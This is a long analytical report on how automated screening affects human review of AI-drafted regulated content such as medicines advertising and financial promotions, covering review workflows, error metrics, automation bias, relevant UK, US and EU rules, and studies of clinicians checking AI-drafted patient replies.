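# Human review of AI-generated regulated content: what automated screening does to workload, consistency and escalation

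## What is being reviewed, and where does automated screening enter?

Companies in regulated industries have to check what they tell customers before they publish it. A drug company checks its advertisements, websites, emails and sales slides, and a bank checks its offers of accounts and loans. This material is *regulated content*, meaning text, images or video whose claims and disclosures fall under sector rules. Language models now draft more and more of it. Many companies have also added *automated screening*, software that checks an item against the rules and gives a verdict before or during human review. Vendors say it saves reviewers time and makes their decisions more consistent. It is less clear whether it also makes those decisions more accurate, or how often a wrong verdict from the software leads reviewers to release or stop items they would have judged correctly alone.

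The pressure to automate comes from volume. Eglovitch (2026), in *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion*, quotes Virginia Foley, chief executive of Compliance Forward, who says "We are drowning in ads and promotional advertising" while regulatory budgets stay the same. Foley herself uses generative AI to help write copy, so the technology that vendors offer to reduce the review queue also adds material to it.

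### One advertisement, from draft to release

In an invented example, a brand manager at a medicines company asks a language model for a one-page advertisement to doctors for a blood pressure drug. The draft contains the claim that the drug "cuts the risk of stroke by 40%", a trial citation for that figure, a description of the drug as "a safe choice for older patients" and, at the end, a block of safety information.

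The brand manager submits the draft for *MLR review* (medical, legal and regulatory review), the approval process for promotional material in medicines companies. Dankiewicz's *Time to Review Your Promotional Review?*, which discusses US practice, recommends a submission checklist: an item code and date on the piece, annotated references that reviewers can open, and a completed check of spelling and format. Many companies also have a proofreader who checks the text against house style.

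Three specialists then review the page. Manatt's *Promotional Review Best Practices* sets out a division of labour for American companies in which the medical reviewer checks whether the cited trial reports the 40% figure, whether it was sound enough to support the claim, and whether the context is right for the audience. The regulatory reviewer checks the wording against the drug's approved label and makes sure that risks are prominent enough beside benefits, including through font size. The legal reviewer also checks the page against the label, and looks for false claims, unsupported comparisons, trademark problems and anything that resembles a kickback.

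A figure can match its source and still break a rule. If the drug lowers the risk of stroke from 5 in 100 to 3 in 100, "40%" is the correct relative reduction. But under PMCPA's *2024 ABPI Code* (2024), the British industry code for prescription medicines, a company must never give a relative risk without the absolute risk, and must not call a medicine "safe" without qualification. Our invented draft breaks both rules even though all its references are correct. Some text is also mandatory. According to PMCPA's *Webinar 2 changes to the ABPI Code clauses*, British advertisements need clear and legible prescribing information, except in abbreviated formats. They also need a statement about reporting adverse events. American material needs important safety information and, for some drugs, a boxed warning.

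Each reviewer can accept the page, ask for changes or refuse it. Changes are often negotiated, and Manatt advises reviewers to offer alternative wording instead of just saying no. The proofreader can confirm that the new version contains the changes, so the committee often doesn't need to read it again. *Escalation* is a reviewer's decision to stop an item or pass it to someone more senior or specialized. Suppose the medical reviewer thinks the trial enrolled too few older patients to support the second claim, and marketing disagrees. Manatt advises taking such an impasse to a senior decision maker and presenting the opportunities and risks neutrally.

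Many of the people who do this have other jobs. Gottlieb and Overton (2024), in *Medical promotional review*, surveyed American drug and device companies and got 42 responses from 556 companies. Among respondents without a dedicated review role, 30% spent roughly ten hours a week or more on promotional material. Only 62% of all respondents said that their company gave formal training for it. (The sample is tiny, and both authors work for a company that sells review services.)

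In Britain, a registered doctor or pharmacist who did not develop the material must certify its final form before release. In the United States, the company sends the material to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can respond to a violation with an untitled letter or, if the violation is serious, a warning letter.

Compliance staff, rather than medical reviewers, check the fairness of a financial promotion's offer and its disclosures, often with one qualified supervisor who signs for the firm. Andra Dallas, senior counsel at PayPal, says in webinar remarks on the legal news site Mondaq that disclosure duties for credit, banking and crypto content apply whether a person or an AI tool produced it.

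### Four places for a tool

Software can enter this process at four points, and at each it bears on a different human decision.

The earliest automated screening is a pre-check for the author, before submission. Medicines companies use Veeva's PromoMats system to store and approve promotional material, and Veeva offers a pre-check called Quick Check Agent. Veeva's documentation lists checks for spelling, phrases that may mislead, missing safety statements and the presence of a boxed warning where an American product needs one. The tool does not review the text of the boxed warning. A pre-check can influence whether the author submits the material, rewrites it or ignores the flags. An author can also mark a phrase as allowed, after which the tool stops flagging it in documents for the same brand and country. Veeva does not make the results auditable or reportable, so a company that wants to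 know how many flags its authors ignored would have to keep its own count. If a pre-check works, the easy breaches are fixed before submission, and those that reach reviewers are rarer and probably harder to spot.

In a *gate*, people review only *flagged items*, those that the tool marks as possible breaches, and the company releases *cleared items* without a human reading them. Smita Kurne, a consultant at Tata Consultancy, proposes something close to this in pharmaphorum's *Part 1* on speeding up MLR review: local versions of globally approved material would go straight to approval if the software found no localisation error. Kurne gives no data on how often such a gate would let an error through. At Uber, according to Cory Krasnoff, also on Mondaq, lawyers keep a list of eight or nine high-risk subjects that always need human review, and everything else can move faster. Under a gate,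 nobody makes a decision about each cleared item; the human judgement comes earlier, from whoever sets the rule for clearing. A gate cannot replace the doctor or pharmacist who certifies British medicines advertisements, since PMCPA (2025) holds that AI alone cannot fulfil that requirement.

In a *second check*, people review every item and also see the tool's verdict. The reviewer then decides whether to release, change or escalate the item. In pharmaphorum's *Part 2*, Kurne says a reviewer could override the flag on a claim, comment, edit and accept the claim, or reject it. Veeva's summary for reviewers is a milder form. It rates a document's difficulty as low, medium or high, based on evidence such as comparative claims or clinical charts. The rating doesn't assess compliance, but a "low" could still lead reviewers to spend less time reading.

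Monitoring comes after publication, when any real breach is already public. Under the British code, companies must recertify material at least every two years, but they do not have to certify every possible combination of parts on websites with changing content. A doctor may therefore see a page that no reviewer has read in that form. A tool can scan live pages for a missing disclosure or an outdated claim, and the result informs the decision to withdraw, correct or leave the item. Dallas counts site checking among the tedious yes-or-no tasks that AI already does well, though this is a practitioner's impression without figures.

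### Counting the errors

Suppose that 100 items go through a tool and 10 of them contain a real breach. The numbers are invented.

| | Real breach | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Cleared | 2 | 80 | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real breaches that the tool (or a reviewer) detects, here 8 of 10 (80%). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real breaches, here 8 of 18 (44%). The *false alarm rate* is the share of compliant items that the tool flags, here 10 of 90 (11%).

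Vendors tend to quote accuracy, the share of all items that the tool gets right. Here it is 88%. A tool that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same items but miss every breach. The page for EY's *Smart Reviewer*, a tool for use between drafting and MLR review, gives over 90% accuracy for each module. That figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of faulty items in the test.

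Precision has a similar problem, because it falls as breaches get rarer. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025), human reviewers accepted over 97% of AI-written advertisements. These were ordinary retail-style advertisements, and regulated content may well fail more often. But if, for example, 3 in 100 items were breaches, fewer than one flag in five would be correct at the sensitivity and false alarm rate in the table.

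The effect is worse with a less accurate tool. Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, trained small language models at the bank Capital One to check marketing text against written requirements. Their most accurate model had a sensitivity of 74% and a precision of 64% on synthetic test items, half of which were breaches. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 41% of the compliant items. If 3 in 100 items were breaches, about one flag in nineteen would be correct, and a reviewer would spend most of their time dismissing false alarms.

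The table describes only the tool, so two more terms are needed for what reviewers do with its verdicts. An *omission error* occurs when a reviewer misses a breach because the tool did not flag it, and a *commission error* occurs when a reviewer acts on a wrong flag. When the tool is a second check, the 2 breaches among the cleared items can lead to omission errors and the 10 false alarms can lead to commission errors, though a careful reviewer may catch both breaches and dismiss all ten flags. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow the machine's verdict instead of checking for oneself, and it determines how many of these errors occur. When the tool is a gate, no reviewer has the chance to catch the 2 breaches, and the company releases both.

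Omission errors are hard to count because a reviewer who misses an unflagged breach might have missed it without the tool too. Attributing the miss to the tool requires knowing how well reviewers do on comparable items without it.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

Workload is the human time an item takes. Consistency is how often two reviewers, or one reviewer on two different days, make the same decision about an item. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. Accuracy is agreement with the right answer. In a product brief, Veeva (2025) promises "more efficient and consistent MLR review", which covers workload and consistency.

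Reviewers can be fast and consistent without being accurate. If two reviewers accept every verdict from the same tool, they will agree perfectly and finish early but make all of the tool's mistakes. The same applies to agreement between machines. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a literature review in which two language models sorted abstracts separately, treats agreement between the models as consistency and not as a measure of accuracy.

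In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) report a case involving AI-generated video advertisements for online shops. Seeing the software's findings increased reviewers' workload. Across 60 advertisements, the median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings shown, against 2.9 minutes with them hidden, and reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, against 26%. Consistency apparently increased too. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the findings were hidden, but nearly as many as the others when they were shown. The team could say little about accuracy because nobody had labelled the scenes independently, and some of the extra marks may reflect deference to the software.

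Each outcome also needs its own measurement. To measure workload, a company needs a baseline, and many lack one. *Benchmarking Medical Information Services Beyond the Unsolicited Requests*, a survey of medicines companies, reports that 11 of 15 respondents had no benchmark for the staff needed for medical review of promotional material. A pre-check may also save reviewers work but create more for authors if it sends drafts back to them. To measure accuracy, a company needs items with a known answer, such as *seeded errors*, which are known breaches placed in the review queue to test whether reviewers catch them.

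### Why evidence has to come from other tasks

Direct evidence on compliance reviewers is scarce. Vendors publish claims with few details, and sometimes these are only expectations. For example, pharmaphorum's *Accelerating the content lifecycle* cites a Veeva focus group in which leaders from ten medicines companies expected 38% of the MLR process to be AI-driven by 2028. Purpura and colleagues tested models on synthetic text, without human reviewers. Agarwaal and colleagues tested people, but on shop advertisements that no medicines or finance regulator oversees.

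Better-designed studies exist for medical image reading, where a radiologist looks for disease on scans marked by software; literature screening, where researchers sort abstracts for a review; fact-checking; and data verification, where people check records against their source. These tasks resemble compliance review in the ways that matter most for automation bias. People make the same kind of judgement repeatedly, what they are looking for is usually rare, and a machine provides a verdict on each item.

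One limit of the comparison is pace. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), a single reviewer screened 1,131 records at about a minute each, whereas a promotional piece can take three specialists and a meeting. The percentage of time saved on screening records may not carry over to reviewing promotional pieces.

The rules are also vaguer in compliance than in reading scans. A biopsy can usually settle whether a shadow on a scan was cancer. Some compliance rules are nearly as definite. For example, a British company may not call a product "new" once it has been generally available for more than twelve months, which can be checked by date. But the same code forbids artwork that might "mislead", and Gottlieb and Overton describe the medical reviewer's task as judging the net impression of the whole piece. Two competent reviewers can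 disagree about that, so a tool has more room to influence them and a wrong verdict is harder to prove.

Several people review each medicines advertisement, while many studies in other fields measure readers one at a time. Those studies could overstate how many breaches get through review, because a colleague may catch what the first reviewer misses. That protection weakens if, before they start, all three specialists see that the automated screen has cleared the advertisement.

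Compliance reviewers also work under commercial pressure. Marketing staff sit on the review committee with a launch date in mind, and 69% of Gottlieb and Overton's respondents said existing staff had to absorb the additional review work of a launch. Radiologists seldom work alongside a colleague who wants the scan to be clear. A compliance reviewer who is short of time, with marketing waiting, has an extra reason to accept a verdict that permits release. Studies of image reading or abstract screening would not detect this effect.

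## What do the rules require of the human reviewer?

A gate is lawful only where the rules let a company publish an item that nobody has read. American rules on securities advertising to the public currently forbid that, and so does the British code on medicines advertising. British financial rules are more permissive, at least for a firm's own advertisements. All three sets of rules specify who is responsible for an item in more detail than how carefully that person must read it. They therefore restrict gates much more than they restrict a second check in which the reviewer accepts whatever the tool reports.

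### American securities advertising

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for American securities brokers. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires a registered principal, a supervisor with the appropriate FINRA qualification, to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA. A retail communication is a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must record who approved each one and when. The rules for other material are looser.

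| Material | Duty before use | Could a gate release it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication that recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products | Approval by a registered principal | No |
| Retail communication that does neither, such as general market commentary | Supervision under the firm's written procedures | Yes, if the procedures allow it |
| Post on an interactive online forum | Supervision under the firm's written procedures | Yes, if the procedures allow it |
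| Correspondence, which reaches 25 or fewer retail investors in 30 days | Supervision under the firm's written procedures | Yes, if the procedures allow it |
| Material for institutional investors only | Written procedures; if staff do not review everything first, also training and follow-up checks | Yes, if the procedures allow it |

A gate for the lower rows has to classify items correctly as well as check their content. If a market commentary gains one line promoting the firm's own fund, it moves to the top row and needs a principal's approval. Chatbot messages are harder to classify because FINRA categorizes them by their nature and by how many people receive them.

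The approval paragraph does not specify what a principal must do before approving an item. It would be hard to fault a principal under that paragraph alone for approving fifty items in a row because the tool had cleared them, though the firm would still be responsible for any breach and for the quality of its supervision.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes dropping this requirement and letting each firm decide in written procedures which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. Firms would weigh factors such as the product's complexity, the preparer's experience, any performance data in the item and the firm's past problems. One reason for the change is the speed and volume of AI-generated material. Commenters had also told FINRA that mandatory approval does not fit with extensive use of AI to review communications. Under the proposal, a gate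 could be lawful for ordinary retail advertising if the firm trained its staff, monitored how the procedures worked and kept evidence of this. FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, but it presents no test of that in the notice and asks commenters for data.

For now, principals still have to approve promotional items. Comments on the proposed rule change closed on 11 September 2026. FINRA's rule changes go through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and this one is not among the ten latest entries in the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*, which run from 15 October to 23 November 2026. In October the SEC approved a different amendment to the same rule, which lets brokers show projected performance under certain conditions, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and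 Targeted Returns*.

Qualified principals evidently approve many items that FINRA then finds noncompliant. A principal must approve an item before the firm files it, yet the notice reports that between 2023 and 2025 FINRA's staff found 10% of 172,898 items filed after first use noncompliant, and 24% of 4,501 items filed before first use. Among 1,295 items from firms in their first year of membership, the rate was 69%. These figures include technical violations and cover only material that firms must file, so they may not represent financial advertising in general. FINRA also does not report which firms used automated screening.

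Breach rates this different would make the same gate safe at one firm and useless at another. Take the invented tool from the earlier table, which catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 11% of compliant items. If 10% of a firm's items are breaches, about one cleared item in forty is a breach. At 69%, it is one in three. (Breach rates before the principal's check are presumably higher still.)

A category's risk is also easy to misjudge. FINRA proposes to let firms publish funds' self-made performance rankings before filing them, partly because only 13% of such filings were noncompliant, against 24% of everything filed before use. But first-year firms account for most of the breaches behind the 24%. Fund material filed after use is a fairer comparison, and about 10% of it was noncompliant, so the rankings look slightly worse than usual. Firms have ten business days after first use to file,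 and in 2025 staff took another 15 on average to review such filings. A misleading ranking could therefore run for five weeks before the firm heard from FINRA.

### British financial promotions

In Britain, a company without authorisation may not promote investments unless an exemption applies or an authorised firm approves the promotion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook sets out the approving firm's duties in *COBS 4.10 Approving and confirming compliance of financial promotions*. The firm must confirm that the promotion complies before approving it, and must take reasonable steps to monitor it for as long as it runs. Every quarter it must obtain a written statement that nothing material has changed. If it learns that the promotion no longer complies, it must withdraw approval.

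Any authorised firm could once approve other companies' financial promotions. Credit Connect's *FCA announces new screening checks to approve financial adverts* (2023) reported that this had caused harm and that approvers would have to understand the product. Firms now generally need specific permission to give these approvals under the policy in the FCA's *Introducing a gateway for firms who approve financial promotions* (2023), which took full effect in February 2024.

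The firm is responsible for confirming that a promotion complies. Under a separate rule, it must not communicate or approve a promotion unless the people responsible for the promotion's compliance have competence and expertise in the investment or service concerned. Neither rule expressly requires those people to read every item. A fund manager could therefore argue that it may lawfully use an automated screen to clear its own advertisements if a competent person designed the screen, checks samples of its output and is accountable for the results. The FCA could reply that the firm's controls were inadequate, and the outcome would probably depend on how many breaches the screen passed. The fund manager's argument is weaker when a firm approves another company's advertisement, because the firm must then satisfy itself that the particular promotion complies.

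FCA rules clearly require a named person to sign off some promotions. A firm may promote a "non-mass market investment" to retail clients only under an exemption, and the person in charge of compliance oversight must certify that the promotion respects the restrictions. The rules also bar firms from approving a promotion that will take place in a telephone call or "other interactive dialogue". Read literally, that ban would stop an unauthorised company from getting approval for a sales chatbot's live answers, however well software screened them.

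The competence rule concerns the product and does not mention the screening software, so a reviewer can satisfy it without knowing how many breaches the software misses. FINRA's proposal goes slightly further by suggesting that firms may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate an AI tool.

### British medicines advertising

The ABPI Code leaves less room for automation than either financial regime, because a gate cannot replace the doctor or pharmacist who certifies an advertisement. That person examines the advertisement in its final form and signs a certificate stating that they believe it complies with the Code and the advertising regulations, agrees with the medicine's licence and presents the facts fairly and truthfully. In Britain, this requirement also rules out the gate that Kurne proposed for local versions, because a certificate for the global version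 does not cover a local version that has been changed.

The Code allows the signatory to consult the tool's findings as a second check, as long as they also examine the page. But a certificate doesn't show whether the signatory spent half an hour on the page or glanced at it after seeing that the tool had cleared it.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must enable these overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

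Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, so it normally does not cover a tool that screens marketing text. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its use falls within the areas listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring, public services and asylum. Checking a loan advertisement for a missing interest rate is not credit scoring, because the tool does not decide who gets the loan. But Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so a company that used the tool's flags to rate its copywriters might make the tool high-risk.

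The high-risk duties have not yet started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 misplaces the duty to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias. Psychologists trace this bias to interface design, workload, tiredness, training, task complexity and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls most of the rest. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Because the duty is to enable awareness, a provider may also treat a warning in the user manual as enough. A reviewer with a heavy workload may know about automation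 bias and still have no time to check the system's verdicts.

They also point to a gap in Article 6(3). A provider can decide for itself that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. This exempts some systems from Article 14 because they merely support a human decision, although people can rely too much on supporting systems as well.

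Defenders of the Act can answer much of this from its text. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that has no effect would not satisfy it, and Laux and Ruschemeier read it this way themselves. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and "support" could reasonably include enough time. There is also a case for leaving the details open, because researchers still disagree about the causes of automation bias and its remedies, and a stricter duty could push providers towards designs that make people reject correct outputs.

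This is a good reply for systems that count as high-risk, but it depends on regulators and courts reading "effective" and "support" generously, and it does not close the gap in Article 6(3). Enforcement would also be hard, because a single wrong decision seldom proves that the reviewer deferred to the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. They want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI and to bind deployers as well as providers.

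### Human review as an exemption from labelling

Article 50(4) of the Act is more likely to affect a marketing department. It requires a deployer to disclose that text is AI-generated if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A company therefore cannot avoid the label just by accepting responsibility for text that nobody checked.

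Much promotional material, such as an offer of a discount on a bank account, probably falls outside this duty because it does not concern a matter of public interest. A drug company's web page about a disease, or a bank's article on pension reform, could fall within it. The article does not define human review or set a minimum for it. Someone who reads the text and can change or stop it presumably counts as a reviewer. If a gate releases the text unread, there has been no review in the ordinary sense, though a company might claim that it exercised editorial control by setting the gate's rules. The exemption removes only the duty to label, so an exempt item may still need a principal's approval or a doctor's certificate.

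### When the human decision is only nominal

The EU's Court of Justice has considered whether a decision formally made by a person can count as automated when it depends on a machine's output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders, so it was about loan decisions rather than content review. As Laux and Ruschemeier summarise the judgment, the court asked whether the lender's decision rested decisively on the score, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a decision can still count as automated when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act and the staff know about automation bias.

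Article 22 does not apply to the approval of an advertisement, which is not a decision about an individual. The court's question is still useful for judging a second check, because it concerns what the decision depended on rather than whether a person signed it. A reviewer's agreement with the tool doesn't settle that question, since a careful reviewer would also agree with a tool that is usually right. The invented tool from the earlier table gets 12 verdicts in 100 wrong, so a reviewer who judged every item correctly would overrule it 12 times. If a reviewer followed all 100 verdicts, each might still count as a human decision under the rules, but the company would have published the same advertisements without the reviewer.

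## What has been measured on regulated and AI-written text?

There is little direct evidence from compliance reviewers. The closest well-described test of people checking AI-written text had doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients. In medicines promotion, the main figures come from a vendor's conference talks. The published tests in finance measure software working without a human reviewer.

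### Doctors checking AI drafts

Patients of many American health systems can message their doctor through an online portal, and software can now draft the reply. The doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. Like a compliance reviewer, the doctor is responsible for text they did not write.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each reviewed drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelt a medicine's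 name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one corrected them all. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Yet 75% said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

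These figures also imply that some physicians edited a faulty draft but left the error in. For each draft, seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) made no edits, and at least 13 missed the error, so at least four must have changed something else. A company that treats edits as evidence of attention would have counted those four as careful reviewers.

The study had no group of physicians who wrote replies without an AI draft. Doctors working alone also overlook blood clots and give outdated advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses the AI caused. It does show that the physicians let most of these errors through, which matters to a company that relies on human sign-off as its safeguard. The sample was small, though, and the physicians knew that no real patient would receive their replies.

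Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The researchers did not vary the share of faulty drafts, so this is a guess. If the guess is right, a better drafting model would produce fewer errors, but reviewers would miss a larger share of them.

In this experiment the AI wrote the text and no second tool checked it, so the result is about how people read AI drafts, not about automated screening. A screen would probably have caught the misspelt medicine, and perhaps the old vaccine advice if someone kept its rules up to date. The other two errors are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice what the draft leaves out, as with an advertisement that omits an important risk.

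Good writing is also a poor guide to accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals rated 20 replies to patients, half written by a GPT model and half by doctors. The model's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

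### Estimating the editing that drafts need

Drafts could still be worthwhile if they saved enough time. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much editing drafts need. The Dartmouth College team had 146,000 patient messages paired with clinicians' replies. It trained models on 144,000 of these pairs and drew its test messages from the other 2,000.

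The team in this study generated AI drafts and compared each with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing the draft. A language model checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. The team assumed that the clinician would keep whatever matched, add whatever the draft lacked and delete the rest. No clinician edited a draft, and nobody measured time.

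For each draft, this gives the share *k* of the draft that the clinician would keep and the share *c* of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. The score is their harmonic mean, 2*kc*/(*k* + *c*), which is low if either share is low. Seegmiller and colleagues argue that the score is the expected reduction in editing if additions and deletions count equally.

The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt listing the themes of a good reply. Its drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians had written, but the clinicians would have kept only 20% of the draft text. Its overall score was 0.26, and the best small model the team trained scored 0.25. The claim that AI drafts would reduce clinicians' edits by 25–26% is based on these two scores.

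The 0.26 comes from 100 partly synthetic messages, because privacy rules prevented the team from testing the commercial models on real ones. The team also tested small models on 300 real messages, which four paid clinicians had answered without the usual time pressure. On those messages, even the best training methods averaged only 0.14.

Neither score can be converted into minutes. Deleting an unwanted paragraph takes a few seconds and thinking of the right question to ask a patient can take much longer, but the score counts them the same. It also excludes the time needed to read a long draft.

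The method also assumes that clinicians would edit every draft until it matched what they would have written. When the team used one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, the score was only 0.24, so the best model matched a clinician about as well as a colleague did. Many different replies are evidently acceptable. A clinician might therefore send a reasonable draft with few changes, as many of Biro's physicians did with faulty ones. The estimate probably overstates how much editing clinicians would do, and some of the errors it counts as editing work would reach patients instead.

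Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions did so in only 2% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, against 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's news article about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI suggested adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who checked each sentence of the AI's reply for accuracy could easily miss the absence of that question.

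The same article says that physicians "may spend more time editing responses than it would take to write them", but leaves measuring this to future work. It also implies that the hospital's portal already used AI to draft replies. Seegmiller and colleagues say in the paper that they could not use their models on live messages. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, says in the article that doctors he works with report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages, which is an impression rather than a measurement.

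Researchers at New York University found that clinicians saved about 7%, or 20 seconds, per reply when they used an AI draft, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. That implies a reply normally takes a little under five minutes. The researchers warned that reviewing and editing drafts might offset longer-term gains.

Other trials in clinics had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed edits. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. If a compliance team only asks its reviewers whether a tool saves time, they could therefore say yes even when their measured review time has not changed.

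### AITHENA's figures for medicines promotion

AITHENA sells AI review of promotional material to medicines companies. Its founders, William McCully and Hank Du, presented an experiment at a 2026 industry conference. Reuters Events used generative AI to produce its published summary of the talk. The summary quotes Du's figures for how many errors the tool and human reviewers detected.

| | Tool alone | Reviewers alone | Reviewers with the tool |
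|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | About 95% | 70% | No figure |
| Worst-case sensitivity | 91% | 37% | No figure |
| Precision | Lower, no figure | Higher, no figure | No figure |

These seem to be the only public figures of this kind for MLR review, and AITHENA does not appear to have published the study behind them. The summary calls it a controlled study but omits the number of reviewers, items and errors. It also doesn't explain whether the errors were real breaches from past material or seeded ones, or who decided what counted as an error. A company that seeds the kinds of error its tool looks for will get a flattering result. It is also unclear whether the reviewers had their usual time and references.

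High sensitivity is also easy to achieve if false alarms don't count. One of the small models that Purpura and colleagues trained at Capital One detected 92% of the breaches in their test, but it also flagged about 92% of the compliant items, so its flags didn't help tell the two apart. AITHENA's tool is presumably much better, since Du would otherwise have little reason to discuss precision. But he gives no figure for it, so a buyer cannot work out how many false alarms reviewers would have to dismiss.

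The worst-case comparison is even harder to interpret. A reviewer who always has a 70% chance of catching any given error, and who sees eight errors a day, would catch three or fewer on about 6% of days by chance alone. Over 20 working days, there is a 70% chance of at least one day that bad. Real reviewers do get tired, and the 37% may reflect that, but without the number of errors per day, readers can't tell whether fatigue or chance explains it.

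McCully also says that nearly 75% of recent British enforcement cases involve problems that MLR review should have caught. The AI-written summary goes further and presents the 37% figure as the cause of the 75%. Enforcement cases can't support that claim because they involve material that had already got past a company's reviewers, and they don't show how much faulty material reviewers stopped.

AITHENA also claims that AI can save up to 90% of approval time, or about 75 hours per item. The figure comes from "early pilots", according to an earlier talk summarised in Reuters Events' *Break the Approval Bottleneck with AI Accelerated Content Activation*. In that talk, Du says most of the saving comes from cutting the time an item waits for a reviewer. An item can therefore be approved much sooner even if reviewers do nearly as much work as before.

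If 75 hours is a 90% saving, approval originally took about 83 hours, or ten and a half working days. That is close to McCully's average of 15 days for the whole approval process, if he means calendar days. But he says that half of that time is spent on changes to the material, so to save 90% of the total, the tool would have to eliminate most of the changes as well as most of the waiting. Software that starts work immediately also does not shorten the queue for British certification.

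Du's figure of 61% less time for technical review, in which staff check claims against references, might be a better indication of reviewers' effort, but he describes it as an estimate. The summary also says that some financial organisations have cut compliance review time by 98%, but does not name them.

*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reviews similar savings that drug companies report from using AI to write other regulated documents, such as clinical study reports. Merck reported that a first draft took 80 hours instead of 180, including full human review, with half as many errors. Takeda and Weave Bio reported a 97% saving, but they compared two cases with a historical estimate and had no control group. Each figure came from a company that used or sold the tool, and nobody had independently replicated any of them.

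AITHENA's results are best treated as a vendor's report that its tool found more errors than some reviewers did in the vendor's own test. That claim is believable, particularly for missing mandatory information, which software can check for the same way every time. However, the results provide too little evidence to estimate how many breaches the tool would catch at another company.

### Surveys, targets and early users

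Veeva's *AI in MLR* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people who work on promotional material at ten companies. Members of a focus group for Veeva's AI products recruited the respondents from their own organisations. Of the respondents, 39% were reviewers, 39% created or submitted content, and the rest worked in operations and similar roles.

The survey covered people's expectations of AI, so it provides no evidence about how well any tool works. Respondents ranked faster review as the largest expected benefit, and 48% had concerns, including about the accuracy of AI output. The forecast of 38% AI-driven review by 2028, cited earlier, is based on 52 answers. Veeva's *7 Steps to Accelerating MLR* makes it sound more authoritative than it is by attributing it to industry leaders.

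One question in the survey asked about current work, and 82% of the 65 respondents said that unsupported claims or missing references were among the problems they most often spent time correcting. Fewer named spelling, grammar or punctuation (42%) or incomplete or incorrect safety information (31%). These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how often each problem occurs, but they suggest that a copyediting tool would not address the most common complaint. Software that did would have to check whether a source supports a claim, which is much harder than finding a missing statement.

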